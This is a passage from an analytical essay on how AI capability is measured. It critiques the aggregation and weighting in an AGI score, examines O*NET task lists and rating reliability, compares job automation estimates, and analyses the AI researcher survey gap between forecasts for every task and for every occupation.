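The starting figure is 58% instead of 57% because the calculation appears to use 50% for working memory, where the original table has 40%. This difference matters much less than the treatment of GPT-5's zero for memory storage. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, and the harmonic mean would require dividing by zero. Fourati therefore raises any score below 10⁻⁶ to that floor, and describes the floor as a minimum detectable competence.

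The 16% depends on this floor. With scores written as fractions (40% as 0.4), the other nine scores multiply to about 0.0091. Multiplying by the floor of 10⁻⁶ and taking the tenth root gives 0.157, or 16%. If the floor were one percentage point, 0.01, the result would be 0.394, or 39%. With ten abilities, making the floor ten times smaller always cuts the geometric mean by about a fifth, and there is no smallest possible floor. The result also depends on the units, because the paper defines scores on a scale from 0 to 100, and a floor of 10⁻⁶ on that scale would give about 10%.

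No test of memory storage could distinguish one part in a million from one in a thousand, so the choice between these floors has no empirical basis. A floor of one percentage point is also arbitrary, but a test with a hundred questions could detect it.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Fourati notes that the 24% summary is closer to these scores than 58% is. This is weak support for the measure, because the one-point floor raises the summary to 36%, twice the higher score, and ARC-AGI-2 does not test most of the ten abilities.

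The division of abilities also matters more when high scores do less to offset low ones. Merging memory storage with retrieval raises GPT-5's ordinary average by only about four points, but it raises the geometric mean from 16% to 55% and the harmonic mean from 0% to 47%, because the merged ability scores 20% and no ability is left with a score of zero. The list of abilities therefore needs a stronger justification under either of these means than under an ordinary average.

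The same thing happens within abilities. Fourati recalculates on-the-spot reasoning with a weighted geometric mean of its parts, and GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19%. Most of the fall comes from GPT-5's zero for adaptation, an ability it later showed on card sorting. Adaptation is worth one point out of 100 in the original scheme, but full credit for it would raise this version of the reasoning score by 57 points, to 76%.

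Even so, the concern about compensation is sound. *A Definition of AGI* itself compares a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and warns that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would have a form of amnesia. A generalized mean can express this concern when every score is well above zero. When one is zero, the result depends more on the floor than on the system, and it is clearer to report "no memory storage" than any average.

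### Weighting abilities by how central they are

Reynolds also objects to equal weights, but on the grounds that some abilities support the others. For example, a slow system can still learn and reason given enough time, but one that stores nothing cannot build on its experience. An ability could be central because others depend on it, because damaging it harms performance elsewhere, or because improving it makes the whole system more stable.

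Researchers cannot ethically disable a person's memory to measure these effects, so the proposal starts from existing human data. Psychologists calculate a "*g*-loading" for each ability, a measure of how closely it is related to general intelligence. Reynolds would base 60–90% of each weight on these loadings and the rest on judgments about which abilities depend on which. One illustrative set of weights gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and memory retrieval, and 6% to speed.

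Applying these weights to the published scores raises GPT-5 from 57% to 64% and GPT-4 from 27% to 30%, whereas the objection suggests the scores would fall. Reynolds's main example of a serious gap is missing memory storage, but the proposed weights reduce storage from 10% to 7% and increase the weight of knowledge, reading and mathematics, where GPT-5 is strongest.

Giving memory storage more weight would lower GPT-5's total only slowly. GPT-5 averages 63% on the other nine abilities, so storage would need about 21% of the weight to bring the total down to 50%, and at half the weight the total would still be 32%. Any weighted average lets strengths compensate for a missing ability. If memory storage is essential to general intelligence, a minimum score for it would reflect that better than a larger weight.

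Centrality weights have an advantage over equal weights because they can be added together, as hours can. If someone merges storage and retrieval into one ability with a weight of 14%, and each still counts for half of it, GPT-5's total stays at 64%.

It is less clear that human *g*-loadings apply to AI. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an analysis of four benchmarks in which a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023–2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The analysis is preliminary and covers very few benchmarks. Still, if the relationships between AI abilities can change this much in a couple of years, weights from human test-takers could be wrong from the start, and weights calculated from AI systems would need regular revision.

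### Whether the scores share a scale

Adding scores assumes that a point means the same thing wherever a system earns it. Reynolds objects that scoring two tests from zero to one does not make a 0.05 gain on the first equal to a 0.05 gain on the second. In the AGI score, one point can be half of the credit for knowledge of culture, a quarter of the credit for avoiding hallucinations, or full credit for doing simple arithmetic quickly. Most users would not consider these equal improvements.

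Without a common scale, a change of tests can reverse a ranking. Suppose system X scores 90% in mathematics and 20% in vision, while system Y scores 50% in both. X leads on average, 55% to 50%. If testers switch to an easier set of vision tests, X might score 30% in vision and Y 80%. Y was already ahead in vision, but it now leads on average too, 65% to 60%.

Equal weights do not solve this problem, because an ability on which systems hardly differ has little influence on how they compare. Of the 30 points gained from GPT-4 to GPT-5, for example, reasoning contributed 7, mathematics and auditory processing 6 each, reading/writing and visual processing 4 each, working memory 2, and knowledge 1. Memory storage, retrieval and speed together have 30% of the weight but contributed nothing.

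On each ability in the AGI score, 100% means performing at the level of a highly proficient, well-educated adult. A system that reaches this level on every ability therefore scores 100% overall however the abilities are grouped or weighted, and a system that gets zero on every ability scores zero. Grouping and weighting affect only the scores in between, but those are the scores that real systems get.

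It also affects how people interpret progress. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja, a co-author of the AGI score, and Hiscott (2025) wrote that the framework suggests "we’re already halfway to AGI". GPT-5 had earned about half of the points, but points do not measure the research needed to earn them. The ten points for memory storage might require one breakthrough or many years of work. According to a note to the essay, Khoja later expressed more confidence in a forecast that gives a 50% chance of a score of at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. This forecast depends less on the choice of weights than "halfway" does. With equal weights, a total of 95% requires at least 50% on every ability, so no system could reach it without substantial memory storage.

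### Reporting ten scores instead of one

*A Definition of AGI* warns that its total could be misleading and recommends reporting the ten scores as well. Listing the scores separately avoids most of the objections. Like the DeepMind profiles, the list needs no weights between abilities and no common scale, and a strength in mathematics cannot hide a zero for memory. Someone choosing a system to help a client over several months can check the memory storage score, which someone who needs a single document proofread can ignore.

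The weights within each ability still affect its score, as they do in the DeepMind framework. GPT-5 scores 40% for visual processing, but would score 29% if the four parts of that ability counted equally. Reynolds adds that the score for a whole domain can stay stable while performance improves on some questions and worsens on others. Someone who wants a model to identify rhythms would learn more from GPT-5's zero on that part of hearing than from its 60% for hearing as a whole.

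Readers may also count the entries in a profile, which again gives each ability equal weight. GPT-5 scored below 50% on five of the ten published abilities. Merging the two memory abilities would change this to four of nine, and merging the three kinds of learned knowledge instead would change it to five of eight. The number of abilities at full human level also depends on how they are grouped. GPT-5 reached 100% in mathematics and in reading and writing, but merging these with general knowledge would leave it with no abilities at 100%.

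## O*NET: how job analysts divide and weight work

The ten abilities in the AGI score come from research on human abilities. Job analysis, a branch of industrial psychology, starts from work instead and describes each job by its tasks and requirements. Much of the research on AI and employment takes its tasks from one job-analysis database, O*NET. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) reports that O*NET version 30.2 covers 923 occupations and 18,796 occupation-task pairs, or about 20 tasks per occupation.

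### Tasks and the activities that group them

O*NET describes an economist's job in 13 tasks, including analyzing data, giving economic advice and reviewing documents. Each task belongs to exactly one occupation, as O*NET's *Task Statements* explains, so a lawyer's document review is a separate task. The wording usually differs too. Mouchel and colleagues found that only about 2% of distinct task texts appear in more than one occupation.

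To make occupations comparable, analysts link each task to one or more detailed work activities, which are worded to fit several jobs. O*NET's *GWAs to IWAs to DWAs* assigns each detailed activity to one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity to one generalized activity.

| Level | Entries | Where an economist's advice appears |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized activity | 41 | with every kind of consultation and advice |
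| Intermediate activity | 332 | with advice on related subjects |
| Detailed activity | 2,087 | with very similar advice in other jobs |
| Task | 18,796 | only in the economist's list |

The same AI system can get very different scores depending on whether we count the detailed activities it can do or the links between those activities and tasks. O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs* contains 24,087 of these links, or 11 to 12 per activity on average. Suppose half of the activities are common ones with 18 links each, and the other half have 5 each. A system that can do only the common half covers 78% of the links, and one that can do only the rarer half covers 22%, although both cover 50% of the activities.

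The number of tasks also changes between releases. O*NET's *Task Statements* had 19,281 entries in release 28.3 and 18,796 in release 30.1. Such revisions can change an AI system's score, as updates to a living benchmark can.

### Who writes the tasks and who rates them

Analysts write the task statements, and workers and occupational experts rate them. O*NET replaced the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991), which summarized each job in a lead statement, then listed its task elements and finally its "may" items, duties that only some workers had. In O*NET, survey answers determine which tasks are central to a job. Surveyed workers can also write in tasks they think are missing, and analysts review these suggestions. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* records that a source combining AI and subject experts also identified new drone-related tasks for 55 occupations.

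Workers say whether each task is relevant to their job, how often they do it (on a seven-point scale from "yearly or less" to "hourly or more") and how important it is, from 1 to 5. O*NET's *Task Ratings* publishes the results for 911 occupations, with sample sizes and margins of error.

O*NET classifies a task as "core" if at least 67% of workers call it relevant and its average importance is at least 3, and as "supplemental" otherwise. Suppose 20 of 30 economists surveyed say they testify at public hearings. Relevance is 66.7%, so testifying is supplemental, even if all 20 consider it extremely important. One more "yes" would raise relevance to 70% and make testifying core. In an exposure score that gives supplemental tasks half the weight of core tasks, that answer would double the task's weight. With 30 respondents, the margin of error on the relevance figure is about 17 percentage points.

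Importance ratings make poor weights. The average rating of every core task lies between 3 and 5, so the most important core task counts at most 1.67 times as much as the least important, even though a full-time worker does an hourly task roughly 2,000 times as often as a yearly one. The weights also depend on how analysts divide the work. If an analyst splits a task rated 4 into two, and workers rate each part 4, the same work gets twice the weight.

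Hours can be added across tasks, but the O*NET survey has no question about how long a task takes. Mouchel and colleagues therefore use estimates of working time that Bouquet and Sheffi derived from the survey answers on relevance and frequency. An estimate based on frequency alone can badly underestimate the time spent on an annual budget that takes three weeks to prepare.

### Older methods and a rule for when to stop

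O*NET's average of 20 tasks per occupation is low by the standards of job analysis. Employers have long used task inventories, questionnaires that list a job's tasks in detail for workers to rate. Dierdorff and Wilson's *A Meta-Analysis of Job Analysis Reliability* (2003) uses standard questionnaire lengths of 100, 200 and 300 items in its calculations, chosen to match typical projects. An employer designing a training course needs this detail, but someone comparing hundreds of occupations may prefer a shorter list, because every extra item takes up the time of many workers.

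The psychologist Sidney Fine developed functional job analysis, which rates the complexity of work separately for data, people and things. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* used similar ratings in its job codes. In the code for a cloth printer, 652.382-010, the middle digits 3, 8 and 2 mean that the job involves compiling data, taking instructions from people and operating machines. These ratings describe how demanding the work is without counting tasks, so they don't rise merely because an analyst lists more tasks.

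Neither method has a rule for how far to divide a task. *The atomic structure of work* (Gao and Huang, 2026) traces attempts to break work into smaller parts back to Frank and Lillian Gilbreth, who studied the elementary motions in manual jobs in the 1910s. In 1967 the psychologists John Annett and Keith Duncan proposed hierarchical task analysis, which divides a goal into subgoals and each subgoal into smaller operations. The analyst keeps dividing an operation until the probability that a worker will fail at it, multiplied by the cost of failure, is acceptably low.

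Suppose an analyst studying a bookkeeper's job divides an operation into steps only when its expected loss exceeds $1. A trainee enters 2% of invoices wrongly, and each error costs $10 to fix, so the expected loss is $0.20 per invoice and the analyst doesn't divide invoice entry. The trainee also has a 5% chance of making a mistake in the tax return, which would cost $8,000. The expected loss is $400, so the analyst divides the return into steps.

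Dividing work more finely where mistakes are more serious makes sense for designing training. But it would distort a rating that counts every entry equally, since the riskiest work would have the most entries. The list of tasks for the same job also depends on who does the work. An analyst studying people would list counting the objects in a photograph as one task, because people rarely miscount them, while an analyst studying an AI system that often miscounts would divide it into smaller tasks.

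### How consistently people rate tasks

One reason to divide work finely would be that people agree more about small tasks than about broad activities. Dierdorff and Wilson tested whether they do by combining 299 reliability estimates from 46 studies and comparing ratings of specific tasks, such as cleaning teeth with a water pick, with ratings of general activities, such as estimating quantity. Interrater reliability measures how consistently different people rate the same items, and intrarater reliability measures how consistently one person rates them twice. On both measures, 1 means perfect consistency.

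| Measure | Specific tasks | General activities |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, as reported | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Different raters, adjusted to 5 raters and 100 items | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Different raters, adjusted to 25 raters and 300 items | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Same rater twice, as reported | 0.68 | 0.73 |

The adjusted figures estimate what the studies would have found with equal numbers of raters and items. Ratings of specific tasks are more reliable than ratings of general activities when many people rate a long list, but slightly less reliable when five people rate a short one. Of the 95 interrater estimates for general activities, 83 came from a single instrument, the Position Analysis Questionnaire, so some of the difference may be due to that questionnaire.

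In a larger survey of 47,137 workers in more than 300 occupations, importance ratings were also more reliable for specific items, such as tasks, than for vague items that were hard to observe, such as personality traits (Dierdorff and Morgeson, 2009, *Effects of Descriptor Specificity and Observability on Incumbent Work Analysis Ratings*).

Dierdorff and Wilson also found that raters agree less about how much time is spent on a task than about how important it is. With 25 raters and 300 items, the adjusted interrater reliability for tasks was 0.59 for time spent and 0.82 for importance. This makes it harder to weight tasks by hours. Diaries or direct observation might measure time better than workers' estimates, but they cost much more.

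People who agree about what a job contains may still disagree about how well someone does it. In *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) compared ratings of ten aspects of performance with ratings of the whole job. They found only mixed support for the idea that some aspects are easier to rate reliably than others. Supervisors' ratings of overall performance had an average interrater reliability of 0.52. Later pooled results suggest that supervisors agree more about overall performance than about its separate components.

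Adding raters can improve reliability more than changing how the work is divided. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* similar raters as *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), where *r* is the reliability of one rater. If *r* is 0.52 for one supervisor, averaging two supervisors' ratings would raise reliability to 0.68, and averaging four would raise it to 0.81. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If four judges of an AI system share a misconception about it, averaging their ratings won't remove the resulting error.

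### Splitting a task raises its weight

Asking people to weight tasks may not fully solve the problem of unequal tasks, because decision researchers have found that judges don't reduce the weights of smaller parts enough. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked people to weight the considerations in a decision. The decision always had three objectives, but the experimenters described them with three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more total weight. This happened with several weighting techniques, though the effect was smaller with those that derived weights from judgments of whole options.

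Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, suggest that people start from equal weights and then adjust them too little. Suppose a judge wants the weights for the imaginary office job to match its hours, but starts from equal weights and moves only 40% of the way there.

| Work | Share of hours | Judge's weights for three tasks | Judge's total weights with drafting in eight parts |
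|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | 10% | 24% | 52% |
| Accounts | 30% | 32% | 18% |
| Client work | 60% | 44% | 30% |

Under the judge's weights, an AI system that passes drafting and accounts but fails client work scores 56% on the short list and 70% on the long one. With equal weights, its score would rise from 67% to 90%, and weighted by hours, it would stay at 40%. The judge's weights therefore reduce the effect of splitting tasks but don't remove it.

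In *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen (1998) objected that earlier experiments reported averages for large groups, which cannot show that any particular person is biased. A further experiment found that individuals' weights do change when the list of attributes changes, but not always upwards. In *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001) reported that splitting an attribute can either raise or lower its weight. They think the numbers people give mostly reflect which attribute matters more, and only partly how much more. Once the researcher scales those numbers to add up to 100%, the length of the list affects every weight.

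The evidence for an average effect is still strong. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed five experiments on splitting, and all five found a difference in weights. They also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions, where the structure of the list again seemed to influence the weights. But they found no general tendency toward equal weights, which is some evidence against Jacobi and Hobbs's explanation.

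Warnings don't reliably prevent the bias. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) studied local residents and students who weighted the goals of regulating a lake and river system. The splitting bias still appeared after instructions to avoid it. But Pöyhönen found that people who understood the method better could be less biased. Another remedy is to hide the details at first, so that in the office example the judge would weight drafting, accounts and client work before seeing the eight kinds of document. The split then wouldn't affect drafting's total weight, although someone would still have to choose the three broad headings.

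### Differences within one job title

O*NET has one task list for each occupation, so a junior economist who cleans data is assigned the same 13 tasks as a senior economist who advises ministers. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* shows how much variation this can hide. It uses a language model to extract 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 UK Civil Service job adverts, including 24,048 tasks from 2,818 adverts for economists, or about 8.5 per advert. Many of the economists' tasks must describe similar work in different words, but each advert has its own combination.

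Eight AI models then estimated the share of each task that current AI could do. The average estimates differ from those for standard task lists, including the one in ISCO-08, an international classification of occupations.

| Occupation | Civil Service adverts | O*NET list | ISCO-08 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| HR managers | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Lawyers | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

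The O*NET list gives a much higher estimate than the adverts for economists and a slightly lower one for HR managers. Part of the difference for economists may be real, since British government economists don't do the same work as American economists in banks and universities. The weights also differ, because tasks near the top of the adverts and the O*NET list count more, while all ISCO-08 tasks count equally.

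Differences between tasks in the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in the estimates. Profession and grade together explained 4.0%, and the remaining 31% or so was between roles with the same profession and grade. O*NET's 923 occupations would probably explain more of the variation, because they are narrower than the 31 professions named in the Civil Service data. The 65.3% also depends on how the model divided the adverts into tasks. Splitting a mixed task into an easy part and a hard part increases the variation within a role, even though the work is the same.

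In a sample of 200 of these adverts, the model found an average of 12 tasks per advert and a human reviewer found 8, so the division into tasks was far from certain. Adverts are also an imperfect record of the job, because managers write them to attract applicants and may leave out routine work or mention duties that rarely come up. They are therefore better for showing that jobs with the same title differ than for showing how any one employee spends the week.

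### A list written for people

O*NET's data collection website lists job seekers, educators, employers, software developers and policy makers among the database's users. Hanover College, for example, tells students to look up their target job's tasks to find good résumé wording. A list for this purpose can leave out whatever almost every applicant can do. An economist's task list doesn't need to include remembering what a colleague said yesterday, but an AI system without lasting memory might fail at that. Such a system could perform many of the listed tasks and still be unable to do the job.

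The list can also make AI look less capable than it is. Work that only a machine would attempt, such as rereading a company's entire archive every night, has no entry because no employee does it. Task statements also omit some requirements of the work, so Mouchel and colleagues add facts about the workplace, such as how often workers talk face to face and whether they are responsible for other people's safety. These facts help a judge notice the omitted requirements, but they are the same for every task in the occupation.

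There is still a good case for using O*NET, because it covers almost the whole US economy and anyone can check its tasks and ratings. Most of its tasks, like the abilities in the AGI score, come from outside AI research, which makes it harder to choose tasks that make AI look good. Handel (2016) criticizes many O*NET items as vague or too complex, but finds that they generally correlate with wages in sensible ways. That would be unlikely if the items had no connection to real differences between jobs.

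The database also stays fairly current. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that the August 2026 release updated the task ratings for 205 occupations. Regular updates help researchers follow changes in human work, but they make progress in AI harder to measure because the test changes along with the systems. A researcher comparing a 2024 system with a 2026 one should score both on the same release, then repeat the comparison on the newer release to see whether the result holds.

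## Asking about occupations or about tasks: automation estimates and expert forecasts

*The Future of Employment* (2013), a widely cited paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, also used O*NET data. It gave each occupation a single rating and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. Economists who looked at the tasks of individual workers later put the figure at 9%. AI researchers forecasting human-level machines, by contrast, expected machines to master every task about 70 years before they mastered every occupation. Asking about tasks instead of occupations lowered the estimate of how many jobs machines could do, but made full automation seem much closer.

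### One rating for each occupation

Frey and Osborne started from O*NET's descriptions of 903 occupations, which they merged into 702 to match official employment figures. At a workshop in Oxford, machine-learning researchers judged whether a job's tasks could be specified well enough, given plenty of data, for state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment to perform them. Frey and Osborne kept the 70 occupations about which the researchers were most confident, each classed as either automatable or not.

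Frey and Osborne then fitted a statistical model that predicted these labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as manual dexterity, originality and social perceptiveness. They chose the nine to represent work they expected to stay hard to automate for years: handling objects in unpredictable surroundings, creative work, and work that requires social intelligence. The model gave each of the other 632 occupations a probability of being automatable. They called a probability above 70% high risk and one below 30% low risk. In 2010, 47% of US workers were in high-risk occupations, which they considered potentially automatable in "maybe a decade or two".

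This method gives everyone in an occupation the same rating. Bookkeeping clerks got 98%, so every bookkeeping clerk counted towards the 47%. Other researchers applied the US ratings to their own countries and estimated that 35% of jobs in Finland and 59% in Germany were at risk. Those figures differ only because the two countries have different mixes of occupations.

### One rating for each worker

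In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that people with the same job title do different work. They used PIAAC, an international survey of adults' skills in which workers also report what they do in their jobs.

Arntz and colleagues worked from Frey and Osborne's ratings rather than asking experts to judge the tasks afresh. PIAAC's occupation codes were so broad that each US worker matched several ratings, so they fitted a model that predicted the rating from the worker's tasks and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the worker's possible ratings that were closest to the prediction, refitted the model, and repeated this until the weights stopped changing. They used the final prediction as the worker's rating, and applied the same model to workers in 20 other countries.

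The ratings were lower for people who cooperated with colleagues or spent time influencing others, and higher for people who sold things, exchanged information or worked with their fingers and hands. Only 9% of US workers had a rating of 70% or more. The average for all 21 countries was also 9%, and national figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Differences in the mix of occupations explained little of the variation between the US and other countries. Workers in the same occupation did different things in different countries, which is a good reason not to apply US occupation ratings to Finland or Germany.

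To illustrate the variation within occupations, Arntz and colleagues used another survey with more precise job codes. Only 24% of bookkeeping clerks did their job without any group work or face-to-face contact. The same was true of only 4% of retail salespeople, whose occupation Frey and Osborne had given a 92% chance of automation. These figures show that the occupations contain work the experts may have overlooked, but they don't measure how much that work matters. A clerk who attends a weekly meeting counts the same as one who spends all day with clients. A shop that moves its sales online can also do without salespeople even if no machine can talk with customers as they do.

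A later comparison, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), found that accounting for the range of tasks within occupations lowered the US figure from 38% to 9%, other things equal. The nine-point gap between 38% and Frey and Osborne's 47% must have other causes, such as differences in the data.

### Why the same change could have raised the figure

Suppose bookkeepers have an average risk of 80% and receptionists an average of 60%. If each occupation gets one rating, all the bookkeepers are above the 70% threshold and all the receptionists are below it. Now suppose half the bookkeepers are at 95% and half at 65%, while half the receptionists are at 75% and half at 45%. The averages are the same, but half of each occupation is now above the threshold.

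| Workforce | High risk, one rating per occupation | High risk, one rating per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 150 bookkeepers, 50 receptionists | 75% | 50% |
| 100 of each | 50% | 50% |
| 50 bookkeepers, 150 receptionists | 25% | 50% |

Rating workers separately therefore lowers the total if most people work in occupations just above the threshold, and raises it if most work in occupations just below it. The US figure fell, which nobody could have known without data.

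But variation around an unchanged average cannot explain the whole fall. No one's risk can exceed 100%, so if the average risk for bookkeeping clerks is 98%, at most about 7% of them can be below 70%. (If 7% were at 70% and everyone else at 100%, the average would be 97.9%.) For retail salespeople, whose average is 92%, the limit is about 27%. To put most of these workers below 70%, the model must also have lowered the averages for their occupations, so the fall to 9% also depends on the claim that the original ratings for many occupations were too high.

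That claim may be right, since a bookkeeper's meetings are real work. But the statistical method would have pulled high ratings down even if the original ratings had been correct. Suppose 100 people work in an occupation rated 95% and 100 in one rated 5%. A survey asks them only whether they deal with customers, and 30 people in the high-rated occupation and 60 in the low-rated one say yes. A model given only these answers can only predict the average rating for each answer, which is 35% for the 90 people who said yes and 62% for the 110 who said no. Nobody reaches the 70% threshold for high risk, so the share at high risk falls from 50% to zero. Arntz and colleagues used many more questions, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because no set of survey answers predicts the ratings perfectly.

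Their model also used characteristics of the worker, including gender, education and income. These may reveal differences in work that the task questions miss, but they could also give two people who do identical work different ratings because one has a degree.

Other evidence suggests that the low figure is not just a product of the method. Arntz and colleagues cite a German study by Dengler and Matthes (2015) that used a different approach and found 15% of jobs at risk, close to their own 12% and far from the 59% based on Frey and Osborne's ratings. *Automation, Skills Use and Training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) also started from Frey and Osborne's expert judgments, but used a finer classification of occupations and put 14% of jobs in 32 OECD countries above the 70% threshold.

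They found that another 32% of jobs had a probability of automation between 50% and 70%. With a threshold of 50%, their total would have been 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's figure for the US. The match is partly a coincidence, because the countries differ, but it shows how many jobs are in the middle of the range when analysts rate workers separately. Frey and Osborne's ratings were mostly very high or very low, so moving their threshold would have changed their total much less.

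None of these percentages is a forecast of unemployment. Frey and Osborne considered only what was technically possible, and Arntz and colleagues add that firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and new technology creates some jobs. All the estimates based on the 2013 workshop are also out of date as measures of what AI can do, because the experts were judging the technology of that time.

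### The survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, about 15% of the researchers it contacted. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

Some respondents, chosen at random, forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, defined as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Other respondents forecast the "full automation of labor", defined as the point when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

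If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so the forecast date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. But the 1,714 usable forecasts for tasks gave a 50% chance by 2047, 24 years after the survey, while the 774 for occupations gave a 50% chance only by 2116, 93 years after the survey.

The gap had already appeared in the first edition of the survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The paper called the two questions "logically similar" but found forecasts of 45 years for tasks and 122 for occupations.

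| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues calculated these years from three pairs of years and probabilities given by each respondent. They fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) examined the original answers from 2023 and found a large gap there too.

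| Answer | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, median | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 20 years, median | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 20 years, average | 35% | 12% |

The fitted curves make 2116 look more exact than it is, though they did not create the gap. Half of the occupation group gave probabilities only for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so their forecasts stop at 2073. Adamczewski also found that forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed one large cluster near 0% and another near 100%, so the average is close to few people's actual forecasts.

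A reader who sees only one of the two dates will probably see the earlier one, which comes from the question about tasks. Of 20 articles Adamczewski checked that cited the 2023 results, six gave only the task date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. To avoid this selective reporting, he combined the answers into a single forecast with a median of 2073. He gave the two questions equal weight, although more than twice as many people had answered the one about tasks. Weighting each respondent equally would have produced an earlier date.

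### Why researchers put occupations so much later

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what caused the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the task group was told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the occupation group might have allowed for a war or another catastrophe.

The survey's numbers suggest that disruption is unlikely to be the main cause. On average, respondents gave a 35% chance that machines would do every task within 20 years and a 12% chance that they would do every occupation. If disruption alone explained the difference, respondents would have had to expect a roughly 65% chance that it would prevent automation that would otherwise arrive by 2043. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an essay by a former AI Impacts employee, also doubts that most respondents read the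 wording so closely.

Respondents may instead have included the time needed for adoption in their answers. "Full automation of labor" suggests that machines have actually replaced workers, whereas "high-level machine intelligence" suggests only that such machines exist. If this explanation is correct, many researchers expected employers to keep hiring people for decades after machines could do the same work better and more cheaply. The explanation cannot be tested with the existing data because the survey did not ask for a separate adoption date. A new survey could ask each person when machines will be able to do a surgeon's job and when hospitals will stop employing surgeons.

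Earlier survey questions could also have affected the forecasts. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople, surgeons and AI researchers, and named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Most of the common answers were in computing and mathematics, science, healthcare and management. People often predict that a project will take longer after they have listed its parts, which psychologists call an unpacking effect. Similarly, someone who has just thought about the hardest occupation to automate may choose a later date for all occupations.

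The task group saw different examples. According to the essay on the two questions, its members first forecast dates for four tasks from a list of 39, which included folding laundry, writing a high-school history essay and building a website that handles payments. They were not asked to name the hardest task. If they used these examples to decide what "every task" meant, many would have had fairly easy tasks in mind.

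Researchers can test part of this explanation with existing data, because different people received different items from the list. The essay suggests checking whether people who had harder items gave later dates for every task. The items were assigned at random, so a clear difference would show that the examples influenced the forecast. The same check would work for physical items, such as installing the wiring in a house. If people who had those items gave later dates, some of the other respondents had probably been thinking only of mental work. Everyone in the occupation group had the same four examples, so nobody can run this test on their answers.

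The essay's author guesses that the gap has something to do with how respondents understood "task", but doesn't settle on one explanation. The examples may have influenced them, they may have thought of tasks as only mental, or they may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified. An occupation also includes responsibilities that are hard to list separately, such as noticing that a project is going wrong. If respondents understood "task" narrowly, a machine could do everything they counted as a task and still be unable to do the job.

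The forecasts for single occupations fit this reading. Respondents gave later dates for machines replacing surgeons and AI researchers than for machines doing any of the 39 items, or even every task. The items included fine-tuning a language model, replicating a machine-learning paper, and carrying out a new study and writing it up. These make up much of an AI researcher's work, but someone also has to decide which questions are worth studying and which results to trust. Being asked to name the last occupation to be automated cannot explain the late dates, because that question came after the ones about surgeons and AI researchers. Worries about adoption might still explain them, at least for surgeons.

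A narrow reading of "task" would also explain why looking at tasks had opposite effects in the two cases. Arntz and colleagues rated whole jobs, so one task that was hard to automate could lower the rating of everything else the worker did. The survey respondents could think about tasks one at a time, without asking whether a machine could combine them into a job. The essay recommends caution about treating the task date as an AGI forecast, since most AI safety researchers would not call a system AGI if it could not replace AI researchers.

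Many respondents may also have had no settled view. Those asked for the year in which the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Those asked for probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away, although both formats collect the same information. This difference is much smaller than the 69-year gap between the task and occupation forecasts. Each person answered only the task question or the occupation question, so the results don't show whether individual researchers hold contradictory views about the two. Asking some people both questions would show this.

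Dividing the work by area of AI research gave a date close to the one for tasks. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far their own area, such as speech recognition, had moved towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At a constant rate of progress, the median area would reach that level in 19 years. But areas of AI research do not cover all human work, so this result only weakly supports the earlier date.

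### Newer forecasts

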